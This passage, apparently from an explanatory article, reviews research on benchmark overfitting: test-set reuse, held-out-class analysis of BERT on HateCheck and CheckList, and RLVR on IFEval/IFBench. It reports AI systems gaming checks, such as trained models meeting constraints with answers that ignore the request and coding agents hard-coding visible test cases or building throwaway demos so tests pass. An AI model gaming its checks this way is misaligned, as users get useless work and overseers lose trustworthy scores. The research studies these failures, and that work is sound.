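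Training the proxy on more data raises the achievable true gain only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved for a simplified model that this gain is limited by the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, however hard one optimises. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern closely.

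### Choosing between models by their scores

Developers often run many models on one test set and keep the best. This usually inflates scores much less than training on the test cases does.

Picking the model with the top score is enough to cause some inflation. A test set is a finite sample, so every score includes some luck, and the top scorer was probably luckier than most. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) shows that for equally good models and $N$ independent tests, this "winner's curse" is approximately $\delta/\sqrt{N}$, where $\delta$ depends on the number of models and how much their results vary. For example, if every model had a long-run pass rate of 80% and their luck were independent, the best of 30 models would score about 2.6 points too high on a set of 1,000 tests, and the best of 1,000 models about 4.1 points too high. Real models tend to fail the same tests, which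 reduces the effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that the two leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. By comparison, the median new record on this benchmark in 2025 beat the old one by only 0.8 points.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares this kind of choosing with training on the test data. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five datasets with different hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers fix before training. In each run they picked the best of 30 settings twice, once by the score on a separate validation set and once by the score on the test set. Picking by the test set raised average test accuracy by between 0.08 and 2.81 points, depending on the model and dataset. Models trained on the test examples scored between 98.9%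 and 100%. One network that classifies simple signals scored 64.6% when the researchers chose its settings on the validation set, 65.6% when they chose them on the test set and 100% when they trained it on the test set.

The difference arises because choosing can only exploit luck or shortcuts that the 30 candidates already have, and none of them were shaped by the test cases. Gradient training adjusts thousands or billions of parameters in response to each case, so it can create a shortcut that no candidate would have had by chance. In the thought experiment, discarding failed models leaves a misaligned model's chance of passing at 10%, while training raises it to 100%.

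Choosing settings on the test set also hardly affected the ranking when every model was tuned this way, with only two pairs of neighbouring models changing places across the five datasets. But when only one model had this advantage, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases, so developers who tune on the test set can't fairly compare their scores with those of developers who don't. Fregonara and colleagues also drew their settings at random, whereas developers usually look at past results before deciding what to try next.

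Statisticians call that adaptive reuse, and it can do much more damage. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated it on pure noise. Its 20,000 examples each had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Half of the examples were for training and half were held out. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, because each attribute matched the held-out labels slightly more often than chance and the classifier added up hundreds of these coincidences. Dwork and colleagues almost eliminated the inflation by putting an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. The algorithm confirms when the training and held-out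 results roughly agree, and otherwise returns a figure with random noise added.

By 2019, researchers had been reusing the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks, for almost ten years. To find out how much harm this had done, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets, repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one, where the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

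The models ranked almost the same on the new test sets as on the old ones, and those with the highest original scores tended to lose less. Each additional point on the old test set went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This is evidence against severe overfitting to the old images, which should have made the later models lose the most, since they came after more years of tuning on those images.

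Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how consistently human raters had agreed that an image showed the labelled object, and average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. They could not rule out that reuse had lowered every model's new score by about the same amount. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched images by rater agreement. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on ImageNet remained unexplained, so overfitting can account for little of the drop.

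Reuse may have done so little harm because researchers pay attention mainly to clear new records, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the test set that anyone acts on. Another possible reason is that the models competing on these benchmarks were rather similar, which left less variety to choose from.

The first of these protections is weaker for a behavioural test suite, because a suite reports a separate pass rate for each functionality. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that when a benchmark has many criteria, many more submissions can be the best on at least one of them, and each of those submissions reveals information. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions to stay reliable. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set may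 have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, which is far faster.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to assemble a final one. When the feedback reported only new record average scores, the final model came first on the reused tests but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. When it included the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, this happened in 95% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem. Developers who read HateCheck's 29 pass rates after each change, and work on the lowest, get much more detailed feedback than the ImageNet researchers did, even if they never train on a test case.

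## Experiments that hold out whole kinds of test

Measuring what a model has learned beyond the tests it trained on requires kinds of test that were not in its training. Behavioural test suites rarely come with a spare set of these, but developers can create one by leaving part of the suite out of training. McCoy and colleagues tried this on a small scale with HANS, but BERT's gains on held-out cases were inconsistent, as Luz de Araujo and Roth point out. Their own studies, in 2022 and 2023, developed the idea into a systematic procedure called cross-functional analysis, which gives every functionality in a suite a score from a model that never trained on it.

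### How cross-functional analysis works

The procedure starts with a model that has already learned its task from ordinary data.

1. Divide the cases of every functionality at random into training cases and test cases.
2. Score the model on the test cases before it has trained on any part of the suite. This is the baseline.
3. Train a copy of the model on the training cases of all functionalities and score it on the test cases. This is the seen score.
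4. Partition the suite, for example into its functionality classes.
5. For each part, train a fresh copy of the model on the training cases of all the other parts, and score it on the test cases of the part left out.
6. Once every part has had its turn, average the pass rates of all the functionalities. This is the held-out score.

A held-out score close to the seen score suggests the model learned something general. A held-out score close to the baseline means the model learned only the kinds of test it trained on, and one below the baseline means training made the model worse on the held-out kinds. The gap between the seen and held-out scores is the score inflation.

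For HateCheck's 11 classes, the held-out score combines the results of 11 models, each trained without one class. A developer would probably release a twelfth model, trained on everything, and would have no held-out class left to test it on. The held-out score therefore estimates how the training procedure affects performance on behaviours outside the suite. Holding out each of HateCheck's 29 functionalities, 11 classes and 7 identity groups in turn takes 47 training runs for every starting model, and more if the developer tries different settings.

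The kinds of overfitting the score can detect depend on how the tests are split. Holding out one functionality exposes a model that has only memorised the templates of the others, but the model still trains on tests similar to the missing ones. For example, HateCheck's spelling class has five functionalities, including swapped letters, missing letters and extra spaces between letters, and every case in them is hateful. A model that learns from four of them that odd spelling means hate will pass the fifth.

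Holding out the whole class removes that shortcut, but it also removes legitimate help from related tests. In the 2023 reading-comprehension experiments, most training methods improved BERT's answers to held-out questions about possessive pronouns when it had trained on the rest of the class, which covers personal pronouns and the words "former" and "latter". Improvements were much rarer when Luz de Araujo and Roth held out all three functionalities. Training on related tests can also do harm, as with the paraphrase questions about dating and lying.

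A low score on a held-out class can mean that the model overfitted to the other classes, or that it could not have learned the missing skill from them. HateCheck's counter-speech class consists of posts that condemn hate, some of them by quoting it. Without that class, the training data contain many cases that call a group "scum", all of them hateful, and none that quote the insult to object to it. The baseline helps to separate the two explanations, because a model that has only failed to learn the skill should score about the same as before.

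Holding out an identity group is a much easier test. HateCheck uses the same templates for all seven groups and changes only the group's name, so this split mainly shows whether the model has tied its rules to particular names. Holding out a test type, such as all invariance tests, shows whether training with one kind of loss helps with tests that use another. A low score on this second split is harder to interpret, because removing the labelled tests also makes degenerate solutions possible.

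### Training hate speech detectors on HateCheck

The 2022 study applied the procedure to BERT, using HateCheck's 3,728 cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth first trained one detector on the Davidson dataset (24,783 tweets, 5.8% of them hateful) and another on the Founta dataset (99,996 tweets, 5.0% hateful), setting aside a tenth of each dataset for testing. They then trained both detectors further on HateCheck. One version of this training used half the cases from every functionality. The others left out one functionality, one class, or all cases about one of the seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants).

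They measured macro F1 on ordinary tweets. The F1 score for a label is high only if the model finds most of the text that deserves the label and seldom applies it to other text. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "hateful" and "not hateful", so the rare label counts as much as the common one. A detector that labelled every Davidson tweet "not hateful" would be correct for about 94% of them, but its macro F1 would be about 49%. Before training on HateCheck, the two detectors had macro F1 scores of 69.70% and 71.73% on their own datasets.

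The paper plots most of the later scores as bar charts without giving the values, but it reports the significance tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training on HateCheck had no real effect.

| What the researchers tested | Change after training on HateCheck | p-value, Davidson detector | p-value, Founta detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases of covered functionalities | Accuracy rose | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
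| Held-out identity groups | Accuracy rose | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Held-out functionalities | Accuracy rose | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Held-out functionality classes | Accuracy fell slightly | 0.723 | 0.174 |
| Ordinary tweets from the detector's own dataset | Macro F1 fell | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Ordinary tweets from the other dataset | Macro F1 fell | < 0.001 | 0.020 |

The detectors gained more on held-out identity groups than on held-out functionalities, as expected, since the groups share templates. They did not improve on held-out classes. Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that what the detectors learned carried over mostly between functionalities of the same class.

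A greater readiness to call text hateful probably does not alone explain the gain on held-out functionalities, even though about 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful. The researchers pooled the held-out predictions from the whole suite in both experiments, so a general shift towards "hateful" should have had about the same effect on the result for held-out classes, but accuracy there did not rise.

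They also trained a BERT model on HateCheck alone. On new cases of the functionalities covered in training, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the two detectors first trained on tweets (p = 0.219 and 0.727). On real tweets, it did far worse than both. So after training on the suite, the suite score could no longer be used to tell whether a detector had also been trained on real hate speech.

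To see what had gone wrong on ordinary tweets, the researchers examined those whose predictions had changed most. One harmless tweet asks for a scholarship, with a space after every letter. After training on HateCheck, the detector's probability that this tweet was not hateful fell from 98.46% to 1.39%. All 173 HateCheck cases with added spaces are hateful, so the model had very probably learned that spaced-out letters indicate hate. For another harmless tweet, the probability fell from 98.18% to 0.35%. That tweet used threatening language, which is always hateful in HateCheck.

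Some changes were improvements. For a hateful tweet that calls men disgusting, the predicted probability of being hateful rose from 21.35% to 98.42%, although men are not one of HateCheck's seven groups. The researchers picked these tweets because they were extreme or instructive, so the examples illustrate what the models learned but not how often each effect occurred.

The held-out scores in this study were not completely independent of the held-out tests, because the researchers chose the learning rate, batch size and length of training using a validation set that included some cases of the held-out kind. If this gave the models a small advantage on the held-out classes, their lack of improvement there is more convincing.

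### Three more tasks and a combined score

The 2023 study extended the procedure to the CheckList suites for sentiment, paraphrase and reading comprehension, under the name BELUGA (Behavioural Learning Unified Generalisation Analysis). Since the detectors had passed HateCheck's tests while getting worse at their actual task, Luz de Araujo and Roth now combined both measurements in one number. If $s_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the average pass rate on the suite and $s_{iid}$ is the score on ordinary test data, the generalisation score is their harmonic mean:

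$$G = \frac{2\, s_{\mathcal{T}}\, s_{iid}}{s_{\mathcal{T}} + s_{iid}}$$

When two numbers are far apart, their harmonic mean stays close to the lower one. The reading-comprehension model that passed about 90% of its suite but answered only 3.82% of ordinary questions correctly has a harmonic mean $G$ of 7.33, whereas its plain average would be 47. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of research on this problem, notes that reporting performance on the main task exposes methods that improve one test score at the expense of general correctness.

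Each of the four kinds of suite score has its own $G$. The table gives the published results for BERT before and after training on suite cases alone, with no special method to improve generalisation. Before suite training, every kind of test is equally new to the model, so all four versions of $G$ are the same.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary data | $G$, seen | $G$, held-out functionalities | $G$, held-out classes | $G$, held-out test types |
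|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, before | 91.74 | 72.94 | 72.94 | 72.94 | 72.94 |
| Sentiment, after | 82.34 | 90.31 | 86.58 | 80.95 | 65.98 |
| Paraphrase, before | 91.28 | 74.70 | 74.70 | 74.70 | 74.70 |
| Paraphrase, after | 89.36 | 93.29 | 80.05 | 75.75 | 73.72 |

$G$ is useful for comparing models, but it hides how many tests each one passed. Rearranging the formula recovers the pass rate:

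$$s_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{G\, s_{iid}}{2\, s_{iid} - G}$$

For the sentiment model before suite training, this gives $72.94 \times 91.74 / (183.48 - 72.94)$, or about 60.5%. The same calculation for the other scores gives these estimates:

| Task | Before suite training | Seen | Held-out functionalities | Held-out classes | Held-out test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 60.5% | 100.0% | 91.3% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
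| Paraphrase | 63.2% | 97.6% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

These pass rates are calculated from the published scores, assuming that the same accuracy figure is used in all four versions of a model's $G$. The paper's figures allow one check of this. With an accuracy of 82.34%, a perfect pass rate gives a $G$ of 90.31, which is exactly the seen score that Luz de Araujo and Roth report for sentiment.

The first two sentiment figures alone overstate how much training improved the model. It used to fail about 40% of the tests and now fails almost none, even though the test sentences are new to it. But the held-out classes suggest that it would still fail about one in five tests of a kind that nobody had thought to include. It has also become worse at classifying ordinary film reviews, getting 77 of the 436 test reviews wrong, compared with 36 before.

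Training did help with the suite's kind of text. The pass rate on held-out classes rose by 19 points, nearly half of the 39.5-point gain in the seen score. But some of that gain may have little to do with understanding language. The suite expects "neutral" for some sentences, and a model trained only on film reviews made predictions that were too confident for it to give that answer often. Any part of the suite with neutral sentences could teach it to do so, which would raise its score on the neutral sentences in a held-out class. Much of the suite is also about airlines, so training on any of it makes the rest more familiar.

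In the paraphrase task, the ordinary data and the suite have the same two labels, and many of the suite's cases are altered versions of the ordinary questions. The pass rate on seen classes rose by 34 points, but the pass rate on held-out classes rose by only 2.5. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who checked only that and the seen pass rate would have found little reason for concern. Only the held-out scores show that most of the improvement was limited to the kinds of test in the training data.

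The 55.0% pass rate on held-out test types is below the sentiment baseline because one of the three models behind it is the one that trained without labelled tests and ended up giving nearly all film reviews the same label. Even the low $G$ score of 65.98 is too high if it combines that model's pass rates with the 82.34% accuracy of the model that trained on everything, as assumed in the calculation, and not with the first model's own far lower accuracy.

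For reading comprehension, the plainly trained model did so badly on ordinary passages that we can learn little about the suite from its $G$. A variant that still scored 84.03% on those passages is more informative. By the same calculation, its seen pass rate was about 98%, up from 56% before suite training. Its pass rates were about 58% on held-out functionalities and 54% on held-out classes, so nearly all of the 42-point improvement was score inflation.

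Luz de Araujo and Roth tried 24 combinations of training data and method on each task. In all of them, $G$ was higher for seen tests than for any kind of held-out test. The score for held-out classes was significantly higher than the baseline in 20 of the 24 combinations for sentiment, seven for paraphrase and none for reading comprehension. Because a seen score near 100% came with real progress on new kinds of test in one task and almost none in another, a reader can't apply a standard correction to scores from a suite the model was trained on.

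### What held-out classes stand in for

Researchers hold out a class to imitate a behaviour that the suite's writers overlooked. The imitation is imperfect because the same people wrote all the classes, often with similar templates, vocabulary and topics. A model trained on ten of HateCheck's classes has already learned much of the style of the eleventh. It would not have this advantage on a failure that appears only in real users' messages, so the held-out scores are probably still somewhat too high.

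Holding out whole sources of data is one way to remove the common style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to override a language model's instructions. Each classifier trains on every dataset except one and is tested on the one left out. The paper also compares this with holding out whole categories of attack. Developers can hold out whole sources of behavioural tests only if they have several suites by different authors for the same task.

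Another weakness is that people sort tests into classes by their apparent subject, which may poorly predict how training on one test affects another. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, examined this for values taken from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. They trained copies of four language models, with about 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. For each of 49 training values, they measured how the model's choices changed in staged conflicts involving any of 66 values. BELUGA does the reverse, training a model on everything except one part.

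Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how much training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between a model's internal activity when it followed each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.45. This suggests that a held-out class may be much closer to the training data, or much further from it, than its name implies, although the result may not carry over from values to linguistic functionalities.

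### Evidence from larger language models

Both studies used BERT, which has a few hundred million parameters at most and learns each task almost entirely from the examples it is given. Today's large language models can often handle negation or a misspelt word before any task-specific training, so a shortcut may help them less, but they also have more than enough capacity to learn one. No published study appears to have tested this by repeating the full procedure on a large language model, training it on a behavioural suite and holding out each functionality and class in turn.

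In the closest follow-up, *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) used instructions instead of training. They wrote 144 rules, one for each functionality in HateCheck and the three CheckList suites. One rule reads "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". They added the rules to the prompts of seven models, ranging from an 80-million-parameter model to the early-2023 version of ChatGPT. They removed the rule that applied to the input to imitate holding out a functionality, and every rule in that functionality's class to imitate holding out the class.

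The gaps were much smaller with instructions than after training. On the paraphrase task, ChatGPT had a $G$ of 77.30 with a few worked examples and no rules, and 80.13 with all the rules added. It scored 78.01 without the relevant rule and 78.78 without the relevant class. The researchers conclude that overfitting to covered functionalities is less of a concern with instructions than with training.

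However, ChatGPT also had much less improvement to lose. The rules raised its score by fewer than 3 points here, while training raised BERT's by almost 19. Removing the one relevant rule took away about three-quarters of ChatGPT's gain. On sentiment, the rules lowered ChatGPT's score from 91.32 to 89.35. Across the models, the rules helped most with conventions, such as when to answer "neutral", and did the most harm to linguistic functionalities such as negation. An instruction can specify what the tester wants, but it does not give a model an ability it lacks. These results therefore cannot show how much a large language model would overfit if it were trained on the tests.

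In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce failures such as deception or sycophancy in language models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing another benchmark for the same failure. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. When the agents tried to improve the score on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

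That is encouraging for developers who have several independent tests of one failure, but it tests a narrower kind of generalisation than BELUGA does. A hidden benchmark for deception is more like a held-out functionality than a held-out class, because the methods already targeted deception. The experiment's rules also barred the agents from training on benchmark examples, whereas BERT trained directly on suite cases.

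Instruction following is a closer comparison because researchers can sort its tests by type of constraint. In *VerIF* (2025), a language model trained on five types, including length, keywords and format, also improved on types missing from its training data, though by less than on the five it trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues varied how many of IFEval's constraint templates they added to the training data, from 5 to 25, and tested each model on both IFEval and new constraints.

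## Language models trained on instruction checks and unit tests

To train BERT on behavioural tests, Luz de Araujo and Roth had to write a smooth loss for each type of test. Developers of large language models can avoid this by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks each one, and the result is the reward. Training makes passing answers more likely and failing answers less likely, so passing the test is the training objective.

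A common algorithm for this, GRPO, compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. If answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers earns the reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If 4 of 16 answers pass and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer then gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all 16 pass, or all fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The formula gives all passing answers to a prompt the same weight, regardless of how they passed.

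### IFEval and IFBench

Each of IFEval's 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one to three constraints that a short program can check. Developers have made training data from its 25 templates, which suit this use because checking is exact and takes little compute. Each template also produces as many prompts as needed when its gap is filled with different numbers or keywords. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA filtered a set of 56,000 synthetic prompts containing IFEval-style constraints down to 40,000, then added 60,000 of its own. By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

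Pyatkin and colleagues built a benchmark called IFBench from 58 new constraints, keeping IFEval's task and scoring method. One constraint requires every word to have a prime number of letters, and another requires twice as many statements as questions. The 300 test prompts attach these constraints to unpublished messages from real chatbot users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the leading models that scored below 50%, although scores above 80% were common on IFEval.

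The researchers also wrote 29 training constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25 to train several models with RLVR. One was TÜLU-DPO, an eight-billion-parameter model already trained on preference data. The table includes AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general requests.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU-DPO, before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
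| After RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After RLVR with an added quality reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The paper's introduction reports improvements from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench, but its tables are a better guide. They list 82.4 and 28.9 as the scores of the finished TÜLU 3 model, which was not the starting point of this run, and 45.9 as the score of a different trained model, based on Qwen2.5.

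A gain of 19 points on constraints outside the training set is much better than BERT's results on most held-out classes, but IFTrain and IFBench are closely related. Both include a constraint, in almost the same words, to place a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. An IFTrain constraint to include a palindrome becomes ten palindromes in IFBench. Another IFTrain constraint is to copy a span of text located by character positions, and the IFBench version uses word positions. For a model trained on IFTrain, many IFBench constraints are therefore more like held-out functionalities than held-out classes.

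### Which training constraints helped

Pyatkin and colleagues added different numbers of IFEval's 25 templates to the IFTrain training data. The IFEval score was highest when they added all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they added.

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. One possible reason is that a model can't satisfy six constraints at once with a separate stock response for each.

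A third experiment changed the range of numbers used in the templates. For a constraint that sets a maximum number of sentences, the test might use values from 1 to 20 and the training data values from 20 to 40. Models trained on ranges that did not overlap with the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test, which suggests that they had partly learned the particular numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

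Finally, the researchers left out one category of IFEval constraints at a time from training. Omitting length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while omitting letter case or format constraints barely changed it. Before RLVR, the model already scored 94.2 on format and 82.9 on letter case, compared with 79.3 on keywords and 68.6 on length, so it had less to gain from training on the first two. The small effect of omitting them is therefore not clear evidence of generalisation. The published scores also cover the whole benchmark, which mixes the omitted category with those the model trained on.

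### Overfitting or harder constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two benchmarks that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone does not establish this, because they deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Writing ten palindromes is harder than staying under 200 words, regardless of what a model was trained on. The new ImageNet test set raised the same problem, and most of the drop there turned out to have causes other than overfitting.

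One way to tell overfitting from a harder test set is to measure the score gap for something that cannot have overfitted. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks for AI agents, does this for a task in which agents design concrete buildings. The agents scored lower on hidden buildings than on the ones they had practised on, but so did the best designs known. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187), and about half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. For IFBench, the equivalent comparison would use scores from people, or from a capable model that had never trained on IFEval-style data.

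Another way to check for overfitting is to keep the test fixed and change only the training, so that the test's difficulty cancels out. The experiment with disjoint ranges did this and showed overfitting to the numbers. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained one model with GRPO and another, on the same prompts, with a method that learns from pairs of passing and failing answers. The GRPO model scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.65 against 79.67) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3), so its advantage was mostly on the familiar constraints that IFEval tests.

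Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, made training data from 433 of IFEval's own prompts and tested on the other 108. Training raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 71.2% to 90.7% on those 108 prompts, and from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench. When they made the data from IFBench's released training prompts instead, the same model scored 82.2% on the IFEval prompts and 34.9% on IFBench. The 8.5-point difference on IFEval is an estimate of how much the model gained from training on IFEval's own prompts. It is a rough one, because each of the 108 test prompts counts for almost a point and IFBench's released training data also include IFEval's constraints. A Llama model in the same study did about equally well on IFEval with either source (88.0% and 88.7%).

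IFBench does not seem to be just a harder test of the skill that IFEval measures. If it were, training that damaged the skill should lower both scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports both scores for an eight-billion-parameter model before and after a stage that trained it to write answers people prefer. The IFEval score fell by 20.8 points, to 45.5, while the IFBench score rose by 0.7, to 23.9. Part of the difference may be a floor effect, since a score near 23 has less room to fall.

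The controlled experiments show that models do overfit to IFEval's constraints, but not how much of the gap this explains for a commercial model whose training data are secret. The rest of the gap, possibly most of it, may be due only to harder constraints.

### Answers that satisfy only the constraint

The AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 because the checking program does not test whether a response answers the request. A useless response therefore earns the full reward if it satisfies the constraints. One training prompt was a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit, with instructions to write at least 972 words, include certain keywords and highlight some sections. The trained model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and did not mention flowers or prices.

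To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. A response that passed the check earned 1 extra if the reward model rated it highly, and lost 0.5 otherwise. Answers to general requests were nearly as good as before, but most of the improvement on IFBench was lost (last row of the table above).

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the damage more directly. They trained small models in five configurations on the 95,373 prompts released with IFBench. On average, the IFBench score rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but how well the answers met the underlying request, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. On prompts where a model failed the constraint before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. Some loss is unavoidable on those prompts,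 since an odd constraint makes a good answer harder to write. But quality also fell by 1.26 points where the model passed both before and after, so training worsened its answers even to requests it could already combine with the constraint.

Yoon and colleagues then changed the reward to favour answers to which the original model would assign a high probability given the request alone. Quality stayed at 4.59, and the IFBench score rose to only 34.64. This suggests that over half of the original 18-point gain depended on giving worse answers, although the new reward may also have limited some legitimate learning.

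Held-out constraints cannot reveal this fault, because IFBench's checks, like the training checks, don't measure whether an answer fulfils the request. What the models learned carried over to new constraints, and it included giving less weight to the user's question. Detecting this requires tests that miss different things from the training checks. Yoon and colleagues used three benchmarks on which a language model judges answers against detailed criteria, including whether they fulfil the request. Ordinary RLVR improved on the untrained models in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

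Released models show the same pattern. In three pairs of OLMo 3 models, the version after RLVR satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. Yoon and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, on a request with the added constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which satisfies the constraint. Without the constraint, it had given an answer that the judges rated 9.33 out of 10.

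### IFBench as a new training target

IFBench scores have risen a great deal since 2025. In November 2026, the top scores on Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, were 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. Models rank differently on IFBench than on general ability. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, listed scores of 54.3% to 58.6% for three recent Claude models, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model follows instructions badly. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to answer the request less well.

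At least some developers now train on IFTrain, the set of training constraints released with IFBench. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes two stages of instruction training, the first on IFEval's constraints and the second on IFTrain's. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), reports 83.13% on IFBench, and its training data include a constraint type with the same name as one in IFTrain. According to both reports, this training can make answers less appealing to people. The second model's developers accepted this and relied on later training stages to correct it.

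This is legitimate, since Ai2 released the constraints for training, but it changes what an IFBench score means. In 2025, the benchmark measured how well models followed constraints that their developers had not anticipated. IFTrain contains constraints closely related to many of those, and few companies publish enough about their data for readers to tell which models were trained on it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, calls IFBench "held-out" and gives a gain of 24.7% during reinforcement learning. Unless the developers also list their training constraints, readers can conclude from "held-out" only that the test prompts were new.

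A test set can be even less separate from the training data. In one experiment, *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shuffles the 95,373 released training prompts and holds out 2,000 as a test set. The paper clearly distinguishes this test set from IFBench, but the same 54 templates appear on both sides of the split, so the score gives little evidence about performance on new constraints.

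### Visible and hidden unit tests

Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare its result with the correct one. Developers use the test results as rewards when they train models to write software. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run code by themselves, also use unit tests, revising a program until it passes. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but the program can overfit to the tests.

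*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) compares two sets of tests on 449 real faults in open-source software. One system wrote a repair for each fault, and another wrote visible tests from the description of the problem. The hidden tests came from the original projects. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 repairs passed the visible tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed hidden ones. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. These figures show how often a pass was misleading before any repairs were revised to pass the visible tests. The paper notes that weak visible tests can be as much to blame as bad repairs.

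Stronger evidence of overfitting comes from *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build or improve other AI agents. The coding agents can see some of the cases that the finished agent must handle, and the rest are hidden. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules that used keywords in a request to select instructions written for the categories in the visible cases. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones. If the hidden cases were harder, that would explain a smaller gain on them, but not a lower score than before the change.

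In the same study, eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Overfitting explains only part of this gap. Across all the agents built from scratch, 58.1% of the hidden runs that the researchers traced were invalid, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted the shortcuts themselves, which removed the uncertainty about causes. They asked seven coding agents to build prediction models and raise a visible test score. In one task, the visible test data described the same people or devices as the training data, but the hidden data described new ones. An agent could therefore raise its visible score by looking up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Two language models judged that 57.1% of the final programs exploited a shortcut. In the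 tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap between visible and hidden error was 1.005 for those programs and 0.012 for the others. Adding a warning against such shortcuts to the prompt lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

Even hidden unit tests check only what a program does, not whether it is the program the user wanted. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a reusable software library. When they could run the tests while they worked, they put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program. The tests passed, but the library was missing or unused.

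### Rubrics as rewards

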